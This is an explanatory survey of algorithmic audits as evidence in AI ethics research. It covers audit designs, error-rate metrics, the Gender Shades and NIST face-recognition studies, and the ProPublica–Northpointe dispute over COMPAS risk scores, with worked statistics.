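# Algorithmic Audits and Documented Harms as Evidence in AI Ethics Research

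## Audits, harms and evidence: the terms and the two research communities

AI ethics studies how artificial intelligence systems treat people, whom they misjudge, and who is responsible for the results. Its best-known studies are algorithmic audits, which examine systems already in use. Examples include ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the 2018 Gender Shades test of commercial face-analysis products. The neighbouring field of AI safety mostly studies severe harms that more capable systems might cause in future. Nobody can audit a system that does not exist yet, so safety researchers use other kinds of evidence, and researchers in the two fields often disagree about what counts as proof.

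### What an audit is

An algorithmic audit is a test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard, usually by someone other than its maker. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) set stricter conditions in *AI auditing*. The auditor must work separately from the engineers who built the system, name a concrete target, measure it against expectations stated beforehand, and aim to hold someone accountable. The expectations can be as loose as a list of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Even a good study of fairness in a toy model that the researchers trained themselves fails these conditions.

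Writers on auditing use the word "internal" in two ways. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation it audits. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, use the word only for an organisation's own audit team. A consulting firm that a company hires to audit its recruitment software is therefore internal by the first definition and external by the second.

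The method comes from research on housing and jobs. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations together. Civil-rights statutes did not yet exist, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, and they needed figures to persuade people. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person audits. Testers of different races, matched on traits such as age and appearance, looked for homes, and a difference in how landlords and agents treated them pointed to race as the cause.

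Two human testers always differ in more than one respect, though, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers therefore turned to correspondence tests, in which they send employers equivalent résumés and vary only a cue such as the name ("Emily" or "Lakisha"). Because they assign the names at random, they can attribute a difference in replies to the name. But these tests cover only part of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the invitation to interview and so missed a good deal of discrimination that happens later.

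Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed extending the method to internet platforms. Their opening example is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for the whole industry and biased to list its own flights first. They saw that an algorithm audit would work differently from a housing audit, which estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually. An algorithm audit usually concerns one company, which makes it closer to investigative reporting, and the company can be expected to resist.

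They described five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers read the program itself.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they survey real users or collect records of what those users saw. Nobody manipulates anything, so causes are hard to establish, and people misremember.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and stores the answers, again without random assignment.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users with characteristics that the researchers choose. This is the nearest relative of the correspondence test.
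- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, paid or volunteer humans take the place of the programs.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly for legal reasons. In 2014, a researcher who ran scripts in violation of a site's terms of use risked prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person hired to click through the same pages apparently did not. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, a 2026 audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, identifies sock puppets and crowdsourcing as the main designs in earlier audits of platform behaviour.

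Code audits remain rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. Access to code may not settle much, because the published code can be incomplete. The social network X has published roughly 615,000 lines of its recommendation system, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. Tests from outside, by contrast, can show how a system behaves but not why.

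The word "audit" has spread well beyond these designs. Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now apply it to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including observational studies in which the researcher only compares outcomes. Such a comparison may leave several explanations possible, whereas an experiment that varies one detail supports a claim about cause. Sandvig and colleagues noted that algorithms had no equivalent of the accounting standards that financial auditors use to check the books.

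### Disparities and harms

Most audits of discrimination report a disparity, a measured difference between groups in errors or outcomes. A documented harm is an injury or loss to identifiable people that has already happened and can be traced to a system's use. Either can occur without the other. A face-analysis product may misread women more often than men in a researcher's test before any customer has relied on it. A benefits system that wrongly cuts off one claimant in ten, regardless of race or sex, causes a great deal of harm without a disparity.

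Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and defined harm as the adverse experiences resulting from a system's use. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources, such as a home, a job or medical care. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the low standing of a social group. One of their examples of this is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names associated with Black people brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest". A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others.

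Quality-of-service harm is hard to distinguish from disparity because it is defined as underperformance for some groups. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) is more helpful here because it lists the effects of underperformance on people: frustration or alienation, extra work to get the product to function, and loss of the benefit it was supposed to bring. A gap in error rates is evidence of these harms only if people in the worse-served group use the product or someone uses it on them.

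Researchers do not always keep the two apart. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use, most of them about discrimination (21) or distortion (29), such as a search engine that favours certain news outlets. He concluded that together they give substantial evidence of existing public harms. But he counted a behaviour as problematic if it caused harm "or potential harm", so the number of audits is not enough to support that conclusion without checking whether each study shows that anyone was actually harmed.

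### Four ways of counting errors

Disparities in prediction come in several kinds, which an example can distinguish. Suppose a landlord's software predicts which of 100 tenants will miss a rent payment in the coming year, and the landlord rents to all of them anyway.

| | Flagged as a risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Paid on time | 16 | 64 | 80 |
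| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group with the predicted outcome, here 20 of 100 people, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, here 16 of the 80 who paid on time, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, here 4 of the 20 who missed a payment, also 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 16 of 32, or 50%.

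The rates have different denominators, and this is where arguments about fairness start. A tenant who always pays will care about the false positive rate, and a landlord deciding whether to trust a flag will care about the positive predictive value. The two are linked through the base rate. If b is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

positive predictive value = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR].

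In a second group of 100 tenants, 50 miss a payment and both error rates are still 20%. The system flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so the positive predictive value is 80%, compared with 50% in the first group. With correct arithmetic, one auditor could report that the software treats the two groups alike, while another could report that a flag means something quite different in each.

The landlord in the example rents to everyone because, if he had turned away the 32 flagged applicants, nobody would know how many of them would have paid, and the first column would be empty. An auditor can compute these rates only where someone has recorded the outcomes for both flagged and unflagged people.

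### Two communities

AI ethics researchers publish in many places, but their two main conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the field as looking for the cause of failure in the social arrangements around a system as much as in its code, and expecting AI to repeat and enlarge existing inequalities. On that view, the natural evidence comes from systems in use and the people they affect.

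They trace AI safety to philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than humans. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its training reward in ways its designers never intended. Here failure typically means that a system pursues the wrong objective, and the worst cases have not happened yet, so there are no victims to interview or records to check. Safety researchers start instead from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a system could come to cause a specified harm. When the danger is a deliberate attack, the threat model describes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*).

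The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers of the same category. They also report that critics of AI safety argue that talk of remote catastrophes draws money and talent away from people AI is hurting today, while critics of AI ethics find its demands for justice or inclusion too vague for engineers to act on.

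Researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it should include all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and that it is arbitrary for the field to treat those topics as marginal. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from older safety engineering, where a safe system is one free of unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They show that the term has since expanded to include social injustice as well as human extinction. Any count of "safety papers" therefore depends on which meaning the counter uses.

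### What each field publishes

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the most detailed count so far. It covers the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are in machine learning, three in language processing and three in ethics, including FAccT and AIES. A language model first picked out papers that seemed to be about ethics or safety. A second, longer pass confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers and recorded the methods and evidence in each. A paper can fall into several rows, so the columns do not add up to 100.

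| Method or evidence | Ethics papers (%) | Safety papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5 | 93.8 |
| Human studies | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Audits | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Deployed systems | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Attacks on models | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Analysis of model internals | 2.2 | 37.6 |

Audits are about twelve times as common in AI ethics research as in AI safety research, and human studies are nearly ten times as common. Silva and Oduro found some mention of harm to people or social groups in 77.8% of ethics abstracts and 11.3% of safety abstracts.

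Audits are the studies AI ethics researchers point to as examples of what the field has shown, but they are a small part of what it produces. About 207 of the 4,226 papers in the ethics column involve an audit. Only 178 have auditing as their main subject, and 111 of those are about methods, tools and access, which leaves 67 that are mainly about an actual audit. Privacy, by comparison, accounts for 949 papers. The typical ethics paper, like the typical safety paper, reports a score that a computer calculated.

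Removing all 949 privacy papers would raise the share of audits only to about 6%, even if none of them involved an audit. An older hand count also suggests that the share is small. Birhane and colleagues found 55 audit papers, including commentary on auditing, from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the conference where one would most expect them. Even if all 55 had appeared in the last three of those years, when the conference accepted 318 papers by Silva and Oduro's count, they would have made up only about one in six.

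The output of safety research also differs from its reputation. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 28 concern control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most of the rest concern interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), attempts to provoke bad outputs, and training methods.

These percentages are approximate, despite the decimals. The model read only abstracts, so it missed any audit that appears only in the body of a paper. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat the coding on samples, and the two models agreed well on which papers to keep in the first pass. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was a real aim of a paper, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The published agreement figures do not cover the method and evidence labels on which the table is based. A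 good many coding errors would erase a difference of one or two percentage points but not a gap of twelve to one.

Silva and Oduro deliberately define safety narrowly, following the policies of the leading AI developers and leaving out most work on the reliability of ordinary systems. Only 27% of the papers in this corpus that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety count as safety here, whereas the two classifications largely agree on ethics. The paper also takes a position, arguing that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed and that the safety field ignores this racism. Silva and Oduro stated beforehand which results would count against them, but they also wrote the definitions, and one of them settled the cases on which the two models disagreed.

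The choice of venues probably matters most. The corpus leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, where AI developers publish much of their testing for dangerous capabilities. Because the count begins in 2020, it also misses the best-known audits: ProPublica's COMPAS analysis, published as journalism in 2016, Gender Shades, from 2018, and the study of racial bias in a US health-care algorithm, published in the journal *Science* in 2019.

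## Testing commercial products on a purpose-built set of faces: Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a photographed face "male" or "female". Overall, the products were right 88% to 94% of the time. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people photographed but accounted for at least 61% of each product's mistakes. The researchers could not see the companies' code or training data, so their test depended heavily on which photographs they sent.

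### Choosing and labelling the faces

Developers usually test face software on public collections of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru began by examining two of these: IJB-A, a US government test set from 2015 designed to be geographically diverse, and Adience, a 2014 set for classifying gender and age. They labelled one photograph of each person by skin type and found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin.

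Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people out of 500. A product could mislabel a third of them and lose only 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Even an auditor who looked at those women separately would learn little, because an error rate of one third among 22 people has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. Many other collections have the further weakness of excluding faces that face-detection software misses, because their makers use that software to pick out the photographs.

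Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their photographs are available on government websites under permissive licences. To include enough women, they looked for countries that ranked high for gender parity in parliament. To include a wide range of skin types, they chose three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in northern Europe (Iceland, Finland and Sweden).

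Gender Shades labelled skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. Dermatologists use it to classify skin and judge the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled every portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The study groups types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so a face labelled one type off usually stays in the same group. The annotators judged gender from the person's name, title and appearance.

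In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share, and Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to work better on people from their own region. All three companies sold gender classification as an online service for software developers. In Sandvig and colleagues' scheme, the test is closest to a sock puppet audit, except that the researchers acted as developers rather than ordinary users.

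### The error rates and their margins

The table gives the percentage of each group that each product mislabelled. The group sizes come from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
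| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

The error rate for women must be the share of women whom the product called men, although the paper describes these rates as one minus the positive predictive value. By that definition, the rate for women would be the share of "female" labels that the product gave to men. Among the South African portraits, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men, so that share would be zero, yet the paper gives an error rate of 23.8% for darker-skinned women.

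With 271 darker-skinned women, the usual 95% margin of error for a rate p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/271), which is 4.8 percentage points either way for Microsoft and 5.7 for Face++ and IBM. Microsoft's true error rate for these women could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 26%, and the rates of Face++ and IBM from 29% to 40%. IBM ranks below Face++ by only about one photograph, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men is far too large to be chance. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on 385 lighter-skinned men, which would be unlikely if its true error rate for them were above 0.8%.

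These margins cover only chance variation in which faces were included, and they are calculated as if the parliamentarians were a random sample, which they were not. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, because official portraits have steady lighting and sitters who face the camera.

They also had to consider whether differences between the photographs, rather than between the people, explained the errors. Most of the lighter-skinned faces came from Europe and nearly all the darker-skinned ones from Africa, and the European portraits tended to be sharper. They checked this using the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. On those 437 portraits, the error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. None of the products mislabelled a lighter-skinned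 woman. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for them could be as high as 10%, but that is still well below the rates for darker-skinned women.

The check makes it unlikely that photograph quality explains the whole gap, but it does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

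The cut-off between the two labels may also matter. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women as men, but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men as women. A company could move its cut-off to misclassify fewer women, but it would then misclassify more men. Moving the cut-off could not have fixed IBM's product, which also misclassified 12% of darker-skinned men.

### The second test, and whether naming companies worked

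In December 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies with company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies the following February. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding products from Amazon and from Kairos, a smaller face recognition company. All three original companies had released new versions within seven months. The table gives the percentage error rates for darker-skinned women.

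| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

The error rates for the three original companies fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM's rate roughly halved, while Microsoft's and Face++'s fell by about nine tenths. The portraits had not changed, so the old errors cannot have come simply from the difficulty of photographing dark skin. The companies could fix most of the problem fairly quickly in software.

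Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, all five products would probably have had similar error rates by then. The comparison suggests that naming the companies led them to improve, but it is far from proof.

The main problem is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have started with worse results and improved just as much. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because it was promoting its product to the police. At least one company that the audit had not named also reacted to it. Kairos released a new algorithm in October 2018, after the second test, and its chief executive said that the research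 had inspired it.

Even if the audit did cause the improvements, publicity may not have been the reason. The named companies had also received a private warning, and the study cannot separate the effects of the warning and the publicity. To do that, researchers would have to measure a larger group of companies first, then randomly choose which ones to warn and which to name.

The improvements may also be narrower than they look. The companies did not have the portraits, but the paper explained how to rebuild the set, so they could have tuned their products to similar faces. The second test also left out any face that a product failed to detect, which would raise the measured accuracy of a product that had begun to skip difficult faces.

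### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results for Rekognition, its face-analysis and recognition service. In a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, said that the researchers had used an old version and had not used the product as a customer would. He said that Amazon had tested an up-to-date version on similar parliamentary portraits and a million other images, and had found no false positive matches at its recommended 99% confidence threshold.

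The complaint about versions is fair for the product on sale in January 2019, because Amazon had significantly updated it in November 2018, but it does not undermine a result from August 2018. Biometric Update reported that Buolamwini had contacted the company and that a retest a couple of months later found no improvement.

The confidence threshold matters more. When IBM repeated the audit on its own new version, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0% for the same version. IBM had counted only the answers in which its product was more than 99% confident. A customer who discards doubtful answers will see fewer mistakes but may have no answer for many people, and in 2017 IBM's product had been least confident about darker-skinned women. A full report would give both the error rate and the share of each group that gets no answer.

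Amazon's own test does not settle the matter, because it measured a different kind of error. Raji and Buolamwini measured how often Rekognition misclassified women as men. Amazon measured how often it wrongly matched one person to another, and reported only these false positives. Wood did not mention that raising the threshold to reduce false positives also increases false negatives. He was right, however, that a test of gender classification cannot show how accurate face recognition is.

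### Government tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agreed with Amazon on that last point. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that many people had cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not tested. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes the same objection on behalf of manufacturers.

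A gender classifier sorts a single photograph into one of two categories learned in training. A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the algorithm declares a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In one-to-one verification, the algorithm compares two faces, such as a traveller's face and the one in a passport photograph. In a one-to-many search, it compares one face with every face in a database.

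Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On high-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. False positive rates were also higher for women than for men. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three.

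So the critics who had generalized too quickly from gender classification to face recognition were right that recognition also had large disparities. The manufacturers were partly right too, since Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. These algorithms were exceptions, so a buyer has to know which algorithm a product uses.

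Gender Shades tested products that were on sale. NIST's test was much larger, but it examined algorithms that developers had chosen to submit, some of them prototypes that no customer could buy. The campaign site Privacy SOS pointed out that Amazon did not submit Rekognition.

Neither study tracked what happened to people when customers used the software on them, so both measured disparities, not harms. A false match can have grave consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States.

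NIST has continued its tests. In 2022, Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that the disparities had shrunk, but that it was hard to tell by how much. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables from March 2025, explains why the two kinds of error need different remedies. False negatives depend heavily on photo quality, so better lighting and camera placement can reduce them. False positives occur even with excellent photos, and one possible cause is that the training data includes too few faces from a group.

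For the false positive tables, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that, overall, 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth produce a match. At that threshold, a search through 10,000 such people would produce 0.3 false matches on average, and more for a group with an above-average rate.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from December 2025, gives examples from one-to-many searches. In one, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. In a third, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

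NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database. Its test database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches occur mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size would reduce the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raise the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. This correction is rough, but it shows how misleading the raw ratios could be for someone with a different database.

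*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that differences between groups persisted in NIST's latest one-to-one tests, in September 2026, even as the ranking of the best algorithms changed. Slides by NIST's Grother show large, lasting gains in accuracy for one American developer between 2017 and 2026. Agencies still using software they bought years ago do not benefit from newer algorithms, and the slides list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

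Results are more encouraging for age estimation, which, like gender classification, analyses a single face. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms developers had submitted to NIST.

### Skin type and gender as categories

Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ from country to country and people within one category can look very different. But *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) points out that the Fitzpatrick skin type scale began as a tool for studying sunburn and that its first version was only for white people. Later versions still represented Black and Asian skin poorly.

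Barrett and colleagues had 165 people label images for skin tone. How much the labellers agreed and how certain they were depended on the order in which the scale appeared and on whether the image contained a face. The team also reviewed 50 papers that used such labels. Only nine described the labelling fully, analysed its uncertainty and reported the resulting mix of skin tones.

This objection applies more strongly to studies that compare neighbouring skin tones than to Gender Shades, which used two broad groups and countries from opposite ends of the skin-tone range. Some labels near the boundary between types III and IV are probably wrong, but random mislabelling would tend to mix the two groups and make the measured gap smaller. Because the groups are so broad, however, the study gives no reason to expect the same error rate for everyone it counts as darker-skinned.

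The gender labels raise a more basic problem. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two categories leave out transgender identities, and that none of the companies explained whether its product was meant to detect sex or gender identity. They used the products' own labels because they were testing whether the products worked as sold. But the audit cannot count it as an error when a non-binary person receives either label, so a product could score 100% while mislabeling every non-binary person it classified.

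Some companies have since withdrawn gender classification or the whole product. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and shut down its service, so nobody can repeat the original comparison in full. Silva and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, audited Amazon's Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI and found that Google had removed gender labels. They criticised Amazon and Face++ for disclosing too little about their training data and for their treatment of non-binary people.

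More accurate labels would not address these criticisms or satisfy critics who think such audits help surveillance tools gain acceptance. Silva and Valença's audit was qualitative and covered legal, ethical and social questions, so it does not show whether Amazon and Face++ still misclassify darker-skinned women more often than other people.

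## Checking predictions against records: COMPAS and a health-care algorithm

Buolamwini and Gebru could mark each answer right or wrong immediately because they had already labelled every photograph. A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, so an auditor has to find out what people did after they were scored. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, did this for the COMPAS risk score in 2016. The main error rates it reported have held up through ten years of reanalysis, some of it by people who set out to refute them. Whether those rates show racial bias is harder to settle, because it depends on which kind of error ought to be equal between groups and on how well arrest records reflect crime.

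### How ProPublica matched scores to arrests

Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, bases its scores on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The company told ProPublica that education and employment were among the factors, but it kept the calculations secret. Each defendant receives a score from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low risk (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

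In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica explains that its reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because the county is large and uses COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

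ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, because Northpointe's guide says the score predicts a new offence in that period. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For the main comparison, it combined medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group. The table shows the results for the Black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in that comparison, with percentages calculated from ProPublica's counts.

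| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated Black defendants higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated white defendants low risk far more often than Black defendants. Northpointe's separate score for violent crime showed a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That score also predicted poorly, since only 20% of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent offence.

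### Northpointe's reply and the courts researchers' rejoinder

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. A short summary of it, *Response to ProPublica*, argues that ProPublica chose statistics that ignored the different base rates of Black and white defendants. The company preferred to measure what share of the defendants COMPAS had flagged went on to reoffend. By that measure the two groups look similar, since 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants had no new arrest.

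In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts. They used the standard from educational and psychological testing, where a test is unbiased if a given score means the same thing whoever gets it, a property statisticians call calibration. Among defendants rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black people were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk. Once their model included a defendant's COMPAS score, age and sex, adding race did not significantly improve its predictions.

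They also checked how well the score ranked people. A randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one about 70% of the time. The figure was 69% for white defendants and 70% for Black defendants.

The score was much less well calibrated by sex than by race. ProPublica found that about 61% of men rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, but only 47.5% of women rated high risk did. By the standard that Flores and colleagues applied to race, the score exaggerated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

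Among other objections, Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had tested the score on the wrong population, because Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole. But they acknowledge that Broward County was giving it to defendants before trial. An audit of a system in use should test it on the people it is used on, so the objection applies more to the county's use of the score than to the audit.

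Flores and colleagues also objected to combining medium and high scores. ProPublica had done so because, according to Northpointe's user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. Flores and colleagues disputed the meaning of the disparity in false positive rates, but their own calculation on a slightly smaller sample confirmed it, with rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they counted only high scores as a flag, the rates fell to 14% and 5%, a larger relative gap.

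Their criticism of one of ProPublica's statistical models was stronger. ProPublica had concluded that a high score meant something different for Black and white defendants, based on a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such a result is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica replied to Northpointe point by point. It conceded one error, overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 defendants, and said it had taken base rates into account in two ways.

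The first was a regression that compared Black and white defendants of the same age and sex, with similar charges and criminal histories and the same record of later arrest. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score. This difference is harder to explain away than the raw gap, but COMPAS draws on 137 questions and the regression controlled for only a few facts. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call this kind of comparison a benchmark test and warn that it can mislead whenever the analyst lacks a relevant fact. Some of the 45% may come from answers about work or schooling, for example, though that would not settle whether a court should hold those answers against a defendant.

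The second was the likelihood ratio, which is the share of defendants with a new arrest who had a higher score, divided by the share of defendants without one who had a higher score. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite: 59% of white defendants with a higher score had a new arrest, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A higher score raised the odds more for white defendants, but they started from lower odds and ended up slightly below Black defendants.

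Northpointe's preferred comparison can also mislead, because outcomes among the people selected can differ even when the same rule applies to everyone, and similar outcomes do not prove that the rule is the same. Gaebler and Goel give the example of a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group. In one group 71% of borrowers repay and in the other 64%, because more people in the first group are well above the cut-off.

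### Why both sides could not get what they wanted

ProPublica wanted equal error rates and Northpointe wanted equal positive predictive values. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both when base rates differ between groups.

The proof only rearranges the formula that linked these rates in the example of the landlord's software. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates, it becomes

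FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two terms are the same for both groups but the first differs, so their false positive rates must differ. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are also equal or the score never flags anyone wrongly.

For Broward County, using ProPublica's counts, the formula gives

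- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The formula also shows how much of the gap the base rates account for. If both groups had had the PPV and FNR of the whole sample, about 0.61 and 0.37, their false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 21. Most of the disparity ProPublica reported is therefore to be expected from any score of this accuracy that treated the two groups alike on Northpointe's measure and missed the same share of new arrests in each.

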